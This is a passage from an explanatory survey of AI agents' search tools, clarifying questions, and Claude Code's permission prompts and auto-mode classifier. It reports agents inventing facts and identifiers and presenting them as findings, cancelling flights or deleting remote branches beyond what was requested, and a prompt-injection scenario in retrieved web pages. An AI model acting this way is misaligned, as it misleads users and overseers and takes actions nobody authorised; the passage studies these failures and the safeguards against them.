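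When only prompted to choose its own searches, the 7-billion-parameter model scored ten points lower than it did with one fixed search. After training, it beat fixed search by about 8 points on question sets that need one fact and 16 points on those that need several, where a second query can help more.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the model's control over its searches. The model with one fixed search wasn't trained on these questions, so some of the difference may come from practice at reading passages and giving short answers. Training without search, a partial check on this, produced much lower scores.

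Tang and colleagues note that part of every score comes from the model's memory rather than retrieval, because the usual question sets rely on public text older than the models. The 7-billion-parameter model could answer 18% of the questions without looking anything up. A company's private files would be a better test, but few public tests use such material.

### How the searching developed

During the first 100 training steps, the 7-billion-parameter model's outputs became much shorter as it dropped filler words, and its reward rose slightly. After that, it searched more often, the retrieved passages made its outputs longer, and its reward rose sharply.

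Models trained with three passages per search did best, averaging 43.1%, compared with 37.5% for one passage and 40.0% for five. Jin and colleagues suspect that one passage often doesn't contain the answer, while five bring in so much irrelevant text that the model may learn to ignore its search results.

The researchers also saw the model search again after it already had the answer, which they describe as checking its own conclusion. In their example, the model was asked for the city and state where the singer behind the perfume Curious was born. The first search identified Britney Spears, and the second returned her birthplace as McComb, Mississippi. The model then wrote that it needed to find out "which city and state that is" and searched for the location of McComb.

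The third search looks more like confusion than checking. It could confirm that McComb is in Mississippi, which the second passage had already stated, but not that Spears was born there. A real check would have been a search for another source on her birthplace.

### Training the search engine for the agent

Search-R1 trained the language model but not the search engine. In *Agentic-R* (2026), Liu, Ma and colleagues also trained the search engine's embedding model, because the passage closest to a query isn't always the most useful, and even a relevant passage can mislead the agent's later reasoning.

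The researchers first had an agent answer questions and saved its queries. For each query, they collected 20 candidate passages. A large language model scored each passage from 0 to 100 on how well it answered the query. The researchers then gave the agent each passage on its own, let it finish answering the question, and checked whether its final answer was right. A passage could serve as a good example only if it led to a right answer and scored at least 60.

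The embedding model then learned to place the good passage z⁺ closer to the query x than the other passages z, by minimising

L = −log [exp(sim(x, z⁺)) / Σ exp(sim(x, z))]

where sim is the similarity of two embeddings and the sum includes the good passage. The loss approaches zero as the good passage pulls ahead of the rest. In the travel policy, such training could move the passage about the manager's agreement closer to queries about hotel prices, if agents that read it gave better answers.

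Liu and colleagues alternated between training the agent and training the embedding model. After two rounds the agent averaged 45.0% on the seven question sets that Search-R1 had used, compared with 41.8% for the same agent with the next best embedding model. The agent also needed about 10% fewer searches on HotpotQA and 15% fewer on TriviaQA. A third round brought no improvement. Two agents from other research groups gained about two points from the new embedding model without further training.

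Both ways of judging passages helped. Removing the judgment based on the final answer lowered the score by 1.1 points, and removing the one based on relevance lowered it by 1.7. An agent can answer correctly by luck or from what it had already learned, whatever the passage says, which may be why relevance still mattered.

### When keyword search does better

An agent can also search without embeddings. The command `grep` lists every line that contains a given string or pattern. BM25, a standard ranking formula, scores documents by how often they contain the query's words and gives rare words more weight. Both can miss a passage that uses different words, but an agent can read the results and search again with a synonym.

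Subramanian and colleagues gave an agent running on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024, commands for searching PDF files. On five sets of documents, its answers averaged 91% of the correctness score of a system with one fixed vector search. On company financial filings, the agent scored higher than vector search, with either 30.4% or 32.7% (the paper reports both figures) compared with 24.2%. But the agent could search repeatedly and the other system couldn't, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the search method.

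In *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison by running two agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6, one with a vector search tool and the other with only a command line for searching and reading the raw files. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions with a fixed collection of documents, the command-line agent scored 80.0% and the vector search agent 69.0%, and the command-line agent cost 29% less to run. It did better because it could look for an exact phrase inside a document, read the lines around it and search again for a name it found there, not mainly because it found more of the right documents.

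Keyword search may look worse than it is because of how researchers set it up. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* found that a well-configured BM25 keyword search could match or beat published vector systems on BrowseComp-Plus when it returned enough results. Once the right documents appeared in the results, getting the agent to recognise them was the harder problem.

Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Embeddings vs. Grep*, found a similar problem in tests of code search. On carefully written queries, vector search led BM25 by 0.121 on a ranking score that runs from 0 to 1. The lead shrank to 0.034 when BM25 could search whole files instead of fragments. When a language model added guesses at the code's function names and error terms to the query, BM25 led by 0.081. The two methods succeeded on different queries, and nothing the researchers tried could predict which would do better.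 Combining their rankings worked better than using either alone.

The harness also affects which search method works better. In *Is Grep All You Need?*, Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) tested ten pairings of models and harnesses on 116 questions about long conversations. When results went straight into the context, `grep` beat vector search in all ten. When the harness saved the results to a file that the agent had to open, vector search beat `grep` in five. With GPT-5.4 in Codex, the score for `grep` fell from 93.1% with direct results to 55.2% with files.

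Even in the direct comparison, `grep`'s advantage is less certain than its ten wins out of ten suggest. In a second experiment, which also used the full conversations, Claude Opus 4.6 in the researchers' own harness scored higher with vector search (92.2%) than with `grep` (89.7%), reversing the earlier result. That harness also gave the agent 15 vector search results before its first search, so its `grep` scores didn't come from `grep` alone.

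Vector search still has clear uses. In a small test for *Agentic Context Management* (2026), it ranked the right passage higher for ordinary web queries, while keyword search did better on science questions. Query wording probably explains much of this difference. Keyword search suits people who know the exact technical term, as *A Multimodal Manufacturing Safety Chatbot* (2025) notes, and vector search suits those who describe what they need in everyday language. On very large collections, `grep` can be slow and does little to rank results, according to *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026), which uses a keyword index instead.

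One advantage of keyword search for oversight is that a reader can see which words in a passage matched the query. A person can't tell from a cosine similarity of 0.96 why the passage matched.

### Searching too much, too little or in the wrong place

*Search Wisely* (2025) defines a search as needless if the model could have reached the same answer from its own knowledge and the steps so far. To measure this in models trained like Search-R1, the researchers interrupted them at each search and had them answer from memory. A second model judged whether the answers with and without the search were equivalent. A search that confirms what the model already believed therefore counts as needless, even though it gives a reader a source to check.

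Needless searches can also make answers worse. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search improved accuracy on answerable questions but made models less likely to decline unanswerable ones. The problem was worse in reasoning models and when the search results were poor. Models declined more often when the results contained evidence that the question had no answer.

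A model can also fail to make the search it needs. One question was which award the expansion of the magazine article "Is Google Making Us Stoopid?" had been a finalist for. Search-R1 searched three times, using nearly the same words as the question, and kept finding the article. It never searched for the book that expanded on the article. It then answered "National Magazine Award", which appears in none of the passages in the published trace. The correct answer was the Pulitzer Prize.

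In another failure, the model had to name the director of a film starring Steve Cochran and Ray Teal. After two identical searches failed, it searched for a film "directed by Sam Peckinpah" with those actors, although no passage in the trace had mentioned Peckinpah. The search returned a passage about him. The model then wrote that it had "found out" that he directed the two actors in *The Wild Bunch* and answered with his name. The passage shown mentions neither the film nor the actors, and the director in the answer key is Louis King.

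Forcing an agent to look at sources doesn't ensure that it looks at the right ones. *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail* (2026) describes agents that had to find a particular scientific paper. In one version, the harness forced 1,720 searches for evidence, and the agents tried to inspect the target paper in only 22 of them. They tried to inspect it in 381 of the 3,478 evidence searches they started themselves.

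### What the queries and passages reveal

An agent's query shows what information the model treats as missing. In the film example, the query about Peckinpah revealed the model's guess before the model presented it as a finding. A program could flag any name in a query that appears in neither the question nor an earlier passage. It would also flag some useful guesses, so a person or a second model would have to review the flagged names. The software can hold each query after extracting it and before running the search. This is also the last chance to keep private information from reaching an outside search engine.

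The retrieved passages show what text the agent had when it answered. A reader of the first passage in the "Revenge" example can see that it describes a mixtape. The log should record each passage's title, location and date, as well as its text, because the source may change before someone checks it. Search-R1 used a fixed copy of Wikipedia, so a reader could look up exactly what the model had read.

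A correct citation doesn't prove that the agent relied on the source, because it may have been able to answer without it and then found a passage that matched. Tang and colleagues describe a test in which researchers remove the retrieved evidence, or replace it with contradictory evidence, and see whether the answer changes. This resembles the swap test for written reasoning, but is applied to retrieved passages.

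Retrieved text can also carry a prompt injection, because the passages go into the same context as the supervisor's request. A hotel's web page could contain an instruction for booking assistants to choose the most expensive room. An attacker only needs to put text where the agent's search will find it. Information tags mark where a passage begins and ends, but they can't stop the model from following instructions inside it. Search-R1 could only search and answer, so an injected instruction could do limited damage. The risk is greater for an agent that can also send email or spend money, which is why some harnesses scan tool results before the model reads them.

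Search-R1's training gave the model little reason to check its evidence or sources. A run that ends in the right answer earns the same reward whether it relied on a careful source or a rumour. The "Revenge" run would have earned the full reward despite the gap in its evidence. The model also searched only Wikipedia during training, so it had little chance to learn that some sources are unreliable or hostile.

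Researchers have begun to reward individual searches as well. In one such method, Tang and colleagues' HiPRAG, a second model judges whether each search was necessary. This can reduce wasted searches, but a necessary search can still return a source the agent shouldn't trust.

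## Experiments on when an agent should ask a person

Search-R1 could fill a gap in its knowledge only by searching documents. But an agent sometimes needs information that isn't in any document, such as which of two acceptable flights a traveller would prefer. It has to guess if it never asks, but asking about everything wastes the person's time and may get a less reliable answer than a database would have given.

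*Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines how an agent can tell when to ask a person for missing information and when to look it up. It uses τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. The agent has a written policy and tools for reading and changing records. A second model plays the customer and reveals its hidden instructions a little at a time.

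### Two mishandled flight changes

In the paper's example, an airline customer wants a later flight. One agent sensibly asks about the customer's preference but also asks for a ticket number that its tools could have retrieved, and the task stalls. Another agent retrieves the reservation and the available flights but never asks what "later" means, and books the wrong flight. A third asks about the preference, then uses its tools to check that the change is allowed and a flight is available.

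To see how common each kind of gap is, the researchers examined earlier τ-bench runs. GPT-5.5 labelled the steps, and people checked and corrected the labels. Of 19,022 steps that involved uncertainty, 89.1% concerned facts about the world and 10.9% concerned the customer's wishes. The largest group, 6,438 steps, involved identifying the right customer, order or reservation. In another 1,751 steps, the agent needed to check a calculation, for example when it arrived at $255 but the tools' figures gave $305. In 645 steps, it asked the customer for something it could have looked up.

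These shares don't show which kind of gap causes more failures. A job may need many lookups and depend on only one preference, but getting that preference wrong can spoil the whole job. The labelling rules also count a customer's email address as a fact about the world, even when the agent has to ask for it to find the account.

### Separating the two kinds of uncertainty

The PROUR system has a model write five separate guesses at what the customer wants and propose four possible next actions for each. The system pools these actions and calculates how likely each one would be if a given guess were right.

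Let pₖ be the action probabilities under guess k, and p̄ their average over all K guesses. H is entropy, which grows as the probability spreads over more actions. Then

User-side uncertainty = H(p̄) − (1/K) Σ H(pₖ)

World-side uncertainty = (1/K) Σ H(pₖ)

World-side uncertainty, which Li and colleagues call epistemic, is how unsure the model is about the next action even when it takes the customer's goal as settled. User-side uncertainty, which they call aleatoric, is how much the choice of action depends on which guess about that goal is right. In statistics, "aleatoric" usually refers to chance and "epistemic" to lack of knowledge, but here the terms only label where the missing information is.

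The table shows calculations, using natural logarithms, for two invented cases with two guesses each. In both cases, the first guess is that "later" means later the same day, and the second is that it means the next day.

| Next action if the customer means the same day | Next action if the customer means the next day | User-side | World-side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search today's flights (100%) | Search tomorrow's flights (100%) | 0.69 | 0 |
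| Check the ticket rules (50%) or open the reservation (50%) | The same | 0 | 0.69 |

The total is 0.69 in both cases, so an agent couldn't distinguish them using a single uncertainty score. Only the customer can settle the matter in the first case, while the customer's answer wouldn't help the agent choose in the second.

PROUR then applies this rule at each step:

1. If user-side uncertainty is above 0.25, clarify by asking the customer.
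2. Otherwise, if world-side uncertainty is above 0.20, verify by looking something up.
3. Otherwise, act.

The agent clarifies the request first because the customer's answer may determine what to look up. For example, it doesn't need to check seats on tomorrow's flights if the customer wants to leave tonight.

The verifier is a separate model whose tools can read records but not change them, so an unnecessary check takes time but can't alter a booking. It must cite a tool result, show a calculation or quote the policy. If it can't, it must reply that it has insufficient evidence.

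The researchers chose the two thresholds using 240 labelled steps from the shop, then tested the rule on 240 steps from the airline. On a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, the rule reached 74%, compared with 54% for a model prompted to pick one of the three options. The thresholds work less well with a different model. With GLM-4-32B as the agent, the success rate was 33.3% with thresholds set for another model and 37.0% with its own, so a developer who changes the model should set them again.

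### How well the rule worked

The table shows the percentage of jobs completed correctly by agents running on Qwen3-8B, a small model. The test had 115 shop jobs and 50 airline jobs, and the researchers ran each three times.

| Method | Shop | Airline | Average | Steps per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 16.8 | 18.0 | 17.4 | 28.9 |
| Ask for consent before changing a record (SABER) | 21.7 | 20.0 | 20.9 | 34.4 |
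| Verify only | 15.7 | 30.0 | 22.9 | 30.7 |
| Best earlier method (Ask-before-Plan) | 23.2 | 24.0 | 23.6 | 23.5 |
| Clarify only | 24.3 | 26.0 | 25.2 | 23.2 |
| A prompted model picks clarify, verify or act | 23.5 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 23.4 |
| PROUR's rule | 27.0 | 29.3 | 28.2 | 21.3 |

With the full rule, the agent asked the customer 2.2 questions and made 4.8 checks per job on average. Verifying alone worked as well as the full rule on the airline jobs but did worse than the plain agent on the shop jobs. The full rule beat clarifying alone by three points on a fairly small set of jobs, so the evidence that agents need both clarifying and verifying is suggestive but not strong.

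PROUR helped stronger agents more, raising the average from 25.2% to 40.3% for Qwen3-32B and from 37.1% to 48.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Part of the benefit came from better wording of the questions, which the researchers had trained a small model to write. When the small model wrote them without that training, the Qwen3-8B agent averaged 22.5% instead of 28.2%.

The rule takes a lot of computation, about 30 model calls per decision. Limiting it to 16 decisions per job raised the success rate slightly, to 29.4%, which suggests that most of the useful questions and checks come early.

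### What a question is worth

A useful question is one whose answer narrows down what the person might want. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, measure this by how much entropy the answer is expected to remove:

Gain(Q) = H(G | x) − E[H(G | x, Q, A)]

Here G is the person's goal, x is the context, Q is the question and A is the answer. E is the average over the possible answers, weighted by how likely each one is.

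Suppose a customer asks for a later flight, which could mean the same day or the next, in economy or business class, and all four combinations are equally likely. The entropy is −4 × ¼ × log₂ ¼ = 2 bits. The table compares four questions the agent could ask.

| Question | Uncertainty left, on average | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you want to fly the same day?" | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| "Do you want the same day in business class?" | 1.19 bits | 0.81 bits |
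| "Which day and which class?" | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| "Anything else?", if the customer always says no | 2 bits | 0 bits |

The first question splits the four possibilities evenly, so either answer leaves two, or 1 bit of uncertainty. The second question has a ¼ chance of a yes, which leaves only one possibility. A no leaves three, or log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, so the second question leaves an average of ¾ × 1.58 ≈ 1.19 bits.

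Information gain doesn't account for how much harm a mistake would do or how much effort the person needs to answer. Asking about the day and asking about the class each gain one bit, even if the wrong class would be a small annoyance and the wrong day would ruin the trip.

An agent can't list every goal a person might have, so Deng and colleagues used an approximation to train a model to write questions. In training, the software knows the true goal and checks how much more likely the model finds it after the answer:

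R = (1/L) log P(G | x, Q, A) − (1/L) log P(G | x)

where L is the number of tokens in the written goal. If the average log probability per token rises from −1.2 to −0.9, the question earns a reward of 0.3. Not asking earns zero, and a question that makes the true goal seem less likely earns a negative reward. The simulated customer gave details only in reply to specific, relevant questions, because otherwise the model could have earned high rewards with vague ones. PROUR uses the same reward for its questions to the customer. For its checks, it measures how much more likely the correct next action becomes.

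Across five agent models, the trained question writer raised the average success rate on τ-bench from 23.6% to 27.3% while asking 1.2 questions per job. A larger model without this training asked 2.6 questions per job, and the average fell slightly, to 23.0%. In a separate test with Qwen3-8B as the agent, Deng and colleagues rewarded the writer for questions that a judge model rated highly. The success rate dropped to 13.2%, from 15.4% with no questions, so questions that a judge model rates highly may not help the agent.

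The same agent succeeded on 17.8% of jobs with the trained questions, and on only 18.0% when it had the customer's full instructions from the start. Asking therefore made up for nearly all of the success lost to missing instructions. Most of the remaining failures had other causes, so the low scores on τ-bench are due more to weak agents than to poor questions.

### Pairs of tasks that differ in one detail

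*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents recognise when they should stop, using 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. The agent should carry out one task in each pair. In the other, one change to the request, the tools or the records means the agent should refuse or ask. For example, an agent has to write a briefing from an approved policy document dated 2024, but the official register lists the approved version as dated 2025.

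An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that acts at random can expect at most 25%. Refusals and questions count equally, so the test measures whether agents notice a problem, not how well they ask about it.

The pairs cover eight kinds of problem, including missing details, contradictory instructions, missing tools and risks that emerge during the job. Among 17 models available in spring 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5%, with Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. On average, the models handled 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out but only 59.1% of those where they should have stopped. Average paired scores were highest for missing tools, at 67%, and lowest for conflicting evidence, at 28%. On pairs with a missing detail, scores ranged from 34% to 69%.

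Models that were good at completing tasks were not necessarily good at stopping when they should. Newer Claude and Gemini models were better at stopping than older ones, but newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at acting and worse at stopping. Agents were also no more careful when a mistake would change something. They stopped correctly in 58.5% of tasks that required making a change and 61.8% of tasks that only required information.

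Some agents noticed the problem too late. An agent asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure might cancel first and then find no suitable seat, leaving the traveller without a flight. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. When the problem appeared only during the task, 74% of the failures happened after it had appeared in a tool result the agent received.

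### Inventing the missing detail

An agent that lacks a detail can also make one up. In an example from *UniACE* (2026), a framework for testing agents, a user asks for a flight to Paris without naming a date, and the agent fills one in. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier test, Noisy-ToolBench, in which agents invented arguments for tool calls instead of asking.

Invented details can be hard to spot. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes an agent that analysed factory data. When asked about defects at a bonding station, it made up a plausible identifier for the station, and the search returned no records. The agent concluded that there were no defects and reported excellent quality. In a controlled test with 72 tool calls, the model, Qwen3-32B, invented 43% of the identifiers. In this case, the agent should have looked up the identifier instead of inventing it or asking a person for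 it.

Newer models still ask about few of the details users leave out. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers for simulated users, most of the omissions were in tasks that required finding information. Only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a question in more than 5% of their runs on these tasks. Of the 609 questions asked across all models, 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, 53% were about one the user had already stated, and the rest were irrelevant.

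Asking can also introduce errors. In one of these tasks, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website only had data for 2024, and all four runs failed. An agent following PROUR's rule might have avoided this by checking which years the site covered.

### One manager, four purchasing agents

Someone who runs several agents can't answer all of them at once. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) compared ways of sharing one person's attention among them. In the experiment, four agents each handled a purchase for the same manager. Each had to choose, from four suppliers, the cheapest one that could deliver within a time limit the manager hadn't stated. GPT-6.1 Sol carried out every step.

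In each period an agent could do one of two things:

- **Work.** The agent picked out the suppliers' current quotes from a list that also included outdated ones, then calculated each supplier's total cost. Neither step required the time limit.
- **Search.** The agent read a packet of six documents about the purchase. If the search succeeded, one of them gave the time limit. The others were decoys, such as drafts, outdated versions and requirements for other purchases.

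It could also send the manager a question, keep working or searching while it waited, and withdraw the question if it found the answer. A script played the manager and answered at most one question per period.

The records contained the limit with probability p = 0.3, and a search found it with probability α = 0.8 if it was there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

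q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)

The first search succeeds 24% of the time. If it fails, the limit is probably not in the records, and a second search succeeds only 6% of the time.

Each unfinished purchase cost 1 per period. Sending a question cost 0.1, and having the manager answer it cost 0.5. A search cost either 0.1 or 1.5. Wang and colleagues compared four policies:

- **Always ask.** The agents never search.
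- **Search once.** Each agent finishes its other work, searches once, and asks only if the search fails.
- **Separate.** The policy weighs each agent's options as if that agent had the manager to itself.
- **Coordinated.** The policy also counts how much each pair of agents would delay each other.

The table shows the average total cost over ten groups of four purchases.

| Manager available | Cost of a search | Always ask | Search once | Separate | Coordinated |
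|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every period | 0.1 | 13.4 | 20.1 | 12.9 | 12.6 |
| Every period | 1.5 | 13.4 | 25.3 | 13.4 | 13.4 |
| A quarter of periods | 0.1 | 42.1 | 44.5 | 33.1 | 31.5 |
| A quarter of periods | 1.5 | 46.6 | 45.4 | 46.6 | 40.3 |

When the manager was always available, searching once before asking was the worst policy because it delayed questions that the manager could have answered immediately. Coordination helped most when the manager was rarely available and searches were expensive.

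A short calculation shows why. Suppose an agent has finished its other work and is waiting for the manager, who is available in a quarter of periods. A successful search saves the 0.5 cost of an answer and an average wait of four periods at a cost of 1 each, for a total of 4.5. With a 24% chance of success, the search is worth 0.24 × 4.5 = 1.08, less than its cost of 1.5. If a second agent is also waiting, a successful search saves another four periods of their combined waiting. The search is then worth 0.24 × 8.5 = 2.04, more than its cost. In this setting, the separate policy never searched and asked four questions per group, while the coordinated policy searched 3.6 times and asked three.

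In this setting, the coordinated policy saved an average of 11.2% compared with the separate one, but the saving varied widely among the ten groups. The researchers' mathematical model, which doesn't depend on those particular groups, predicted 9.4%. In larger simulations, the average saving grew from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48.

Which question the manager should answer first can depend on all the other tasks. In one of the paper's examples, one purchase is urgent but its missing detail is probably in the records, while a second is less urgent but its detail probably isn't in the records. The manager should answer the question about the urgent purchase first. If a third agent joins with a question only the manager can answer, the manager should start with the second purchase instead. The agent making the urgent purchase can search the records in the meantime and will probably find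 the detail, which leaves the manager free to answer the third agent.

An agent can have reason to ask sooner when it has other work to do. If it still has costs to calculate, it loses nothing by asking straight away, because the manager can answer while it works. An agent with nothing else to do may do better to search first. In one calculation, the probability that the manager had to answer under the best policy was 50% when the agent had no other work and 75% when it had one unit left. A low number of questions is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent uses someone's time.

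The experiment left out some of the harder parts of asking. The agents knew from the start what was missing and never guessed, the manager's answers were always right, and the policies were given the probabilities. The agents also recognised all 91 packets that contained the limit and rejected all 276 that didn't. The results are therefore evidence about when an agent should ask, but not about whether it will notice that it needs to.

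### When an answer comes too late

The value of an answer also depends on how much work the agent has already done. An agent might spend 30 actions on a quarterly report before it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such delays with 84 task variants that each lacked some information. The agents couldn't ask for the missing information, so the researchers supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions the job normally takes.

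The table shows the percentage of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. A missing goal means the task doesn't specify exactly what to produce, and a missing input means it doesn't specify which data to use. MCP-Atlas has short tasks that use various tools, and SWE-Bench Pro has software repair tasks.

| Test and missing information | Never supplied | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Known from the start |
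|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 40 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 80 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 33 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 57 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 46 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 63 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 83 |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that an answer about the goal loses nearly all its value after the first 10% of the job, while one about inputs stays useful until about halfway. The first row supports the claim about goals, but in software repair an answer about the goal still helped near the end. The claim about inputs is weak for MCP-Atlas, where an answer about inputs was worth only three points by the 30% mark. Each row covers only 18 to 28 task-model pairs. On a third test, which simulated office work, agents succeeded so rarely that timing made no clear difference. The results support asking about the goal early, especially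 in short jobs.

In 300 further sessions on the office tasks, agents could ask whenever they liked. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Claude completed 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 completed 3%. The model that asked more often therefore didn't do better, though the two differ in many other ways.

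### Questions and permission prompts

A permission prompt appears after the agent has chosen an action. If the prompt proposes the 18:40 flight, the customer can refuse, but this blocks only that booking, and the customer may not learn that the agent took "later" to mean later the same day. If the agent asks before choosing, it can say what it is unsure about and list the alternatives, and the answer can then guide every step that follows.

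SABER, one of the methods in the τ-bench comparison, asks for the customer's consent before the agent changes a record. Agents using it completed 20.9% of jobs, compared with 25.2% for agents that only asked clarifying questions. The consent requests may not fully explain this gap, because SABER also changes how the agent reviews its work and manages its context. The test also didn't measure prevented damage, and a request for consent might be the last chance to stop a mistaken cancellation.

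More than half the questions agents asked in *PersonaCUABench* were about requirements the user had already stated. A supervisor who gets such a question has reason to check whether the agent overlooked or lost other instructions.

Permission prompts have an advantage over questions the agent chooses to ask, which depend on the agent detecting that something is missing. The harness can trigger a permission prompt by a fixed rule, even when the agent registers no uncertainty.

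### Uncertainty that the agent doesn't notice

Before each action, agents in Matsnev's (2026) *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* rated how incomplete the request was, from 0 (nothing missing) to 1 (critical details missing). An agent had to ask if its rating was at least 0.5. Half the tasks had details removed, such as the colour of an item in a shopping request or the place to put a mug in a household task.

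GPT-5.1 asked a question for only 10.5% of the incomplete shopping requests. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 raised this to 12.5%, which suggests that the model rated most of these requests as almost complete. It did better on the household tasks, where it asked a question for 48% of the incomplete ones. GLM-4.7 asked a question for 83% of the incomplete shopping requests, so the problem varies widely between models.

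A general confidence score helps even less. Matsnev points out that an agent can settle on an arbitrary reading of a request and then report high confidence in its actions. GPT-5.1 was overconfident on all five of the study's tests. Rating the request separately made agents better at spotting incomplete requests, but it also took up some of their reasoning, and average task success was 27.0%, compared with 28.6% for the simplest method.

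PROUR can miss the same gaps, even though it doesn't ask the model how sure it is. If "later" means later the same day in all five guesses, they lead to the same action. User-side uncertainty is then zero, so the agent goes ahead without asking.

A check outside the agent could catch some of these cases. The grading instructions in *UniACE* have a judge check whether each value in a tool call came from the user's explicit statements or from the context. A harness could apply the same test before running the call and ask the user about any value that has no source. This would catch the invented date for the Paris flight, but it would probably miss the misunderstanding about "later", because the departure time would come from a real flight search.

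## Claude Code and the approval of tool calls

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally used permission prompts to have users approve or reject tool calls. During 2026 Anthropic handed most of these decisions to a second model, so the two methods can be compared within the same product.

### Prompts, rules and plans

In what Anthropic now calls Manual mode, the agent can read project files without asking. It needs the user's approval for most actions that edit a file, run a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer) or reach the network.

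Users can also write standing rules that allow an action, forbid it or always require the user's approval. Anthropic notes that the harness enforces these rules, not the model. Telling the agent "never push" influences what it tries to do, but if it tries to push anyway, a rule against pushing stops the harness from running the command.

In plan mode, the agent explores the project and writes a plan, and it normally can't edit the source code until the user approves. The user can edit the plan or ask for more planning. When approving the plan, the user also chooses whether to check each edit by hand or let the agent continue in auto mode, where the second model does the checking.

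Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. Some of the plan rejections are probably requests for a better plan, so the gap isn't due only to users paying more attention to plans. A plan is also easier to compare with what the user wanted than a single command is.

### Do people read the prompts?

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering account Anthropic published in March 2026, reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic worried about approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop paying attention to what they approve. The acceptance rate alone can't confirm this, because a careful reviewer would also accept 93% of prompts if 93% of the proposed commands were harmless.

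A better test is to show people a command they should refuse. Anthropic paid for a study in which 1,053 testers did coding work and, partway through, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It allowed only six that a tester had refused, so the two together would have stopped 943.

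The testers may have been careless because they worked in an environment built for the study and had no code of their own to lose. In a blog post, Willison (2026) accepted that confirmation fatigue is real but pointed out that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands.

People did much better in a short test. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Ting Yan, 2026) describes an experiment in which 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. The published figures imply that people who were asked to approve each action blocked about 60% of the seven, compared with about 54% for automated review. More than a third of the prompts in this test should have been refused, whereas nearly all the prompts in a coding session are routine. People may review well when prompts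 are rare and there is good reason for them.

A third group in that study set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. This group blocked the least, about 40%. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they were still prompted for most decisions. A person had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let actions run without approval prompts, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts under time pressure, so users may build up a long record of approvals because they are tired, not because they trust the agent.

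*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) modelled a reviewer whose attention declines with each request, and found that asking for approval of every action could make an agent less safe than asking about fewer actions. This was a calculation, not a study of real reviewers, but it is consistent with the decline among Anthropic's testers.

### Three tiers and a classifier

Anthropic launched auto mode on 24 March 2026, the day Willison published *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). At launch, it sorted each tool call into one of three tiers.

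| Tier | Actions | Check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading and searching files, and anything the user's own narrow rules allow | None |
| 2 | Editing files inside the project | None beforehand; the user can review the changes later in version control, which records them |
| 3 | Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and starting a subagent | The classifier decides |

The classifier is a separate language model, originally Claude Sonnet 4.6. In its first stage, it produces a single token that blocks or allows the action, and its instructions are to block when in doubt. Most actions pass this stage. If it flags an action, the classifier receives the same material again with an instruction to reason before deciding. The classifier therefore uses slow, compute-intensive reasoning only for the few actions that might need it.

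The classifier is instructed to judge what an action would do, not how the command looks. It checks the action against more than twenty rules, which cover irreversible destruction, sending private data outside, weakening security and interfering with shared systems. It then considers exceptions and whether the user authorised the action. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user approves it.

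In an example adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are separate lines of work in Git, a version-control system. They can be local, on the user's computer, or remote, on a server that colleagues may share. The agent listed the remote branches, selected some by matching a pattern in their names, and issued a command to delete them.

In auto mode, the delete command goes to the classifier. Anthropic says the classifier would block it because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and the user might have meant only local branches. The agent then receives the refusal as an observation, along with an instruction to find a safer approach and not try to get around the block. It could delete only the local branches or ask the user which ones to remove.

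### What the classifier reads

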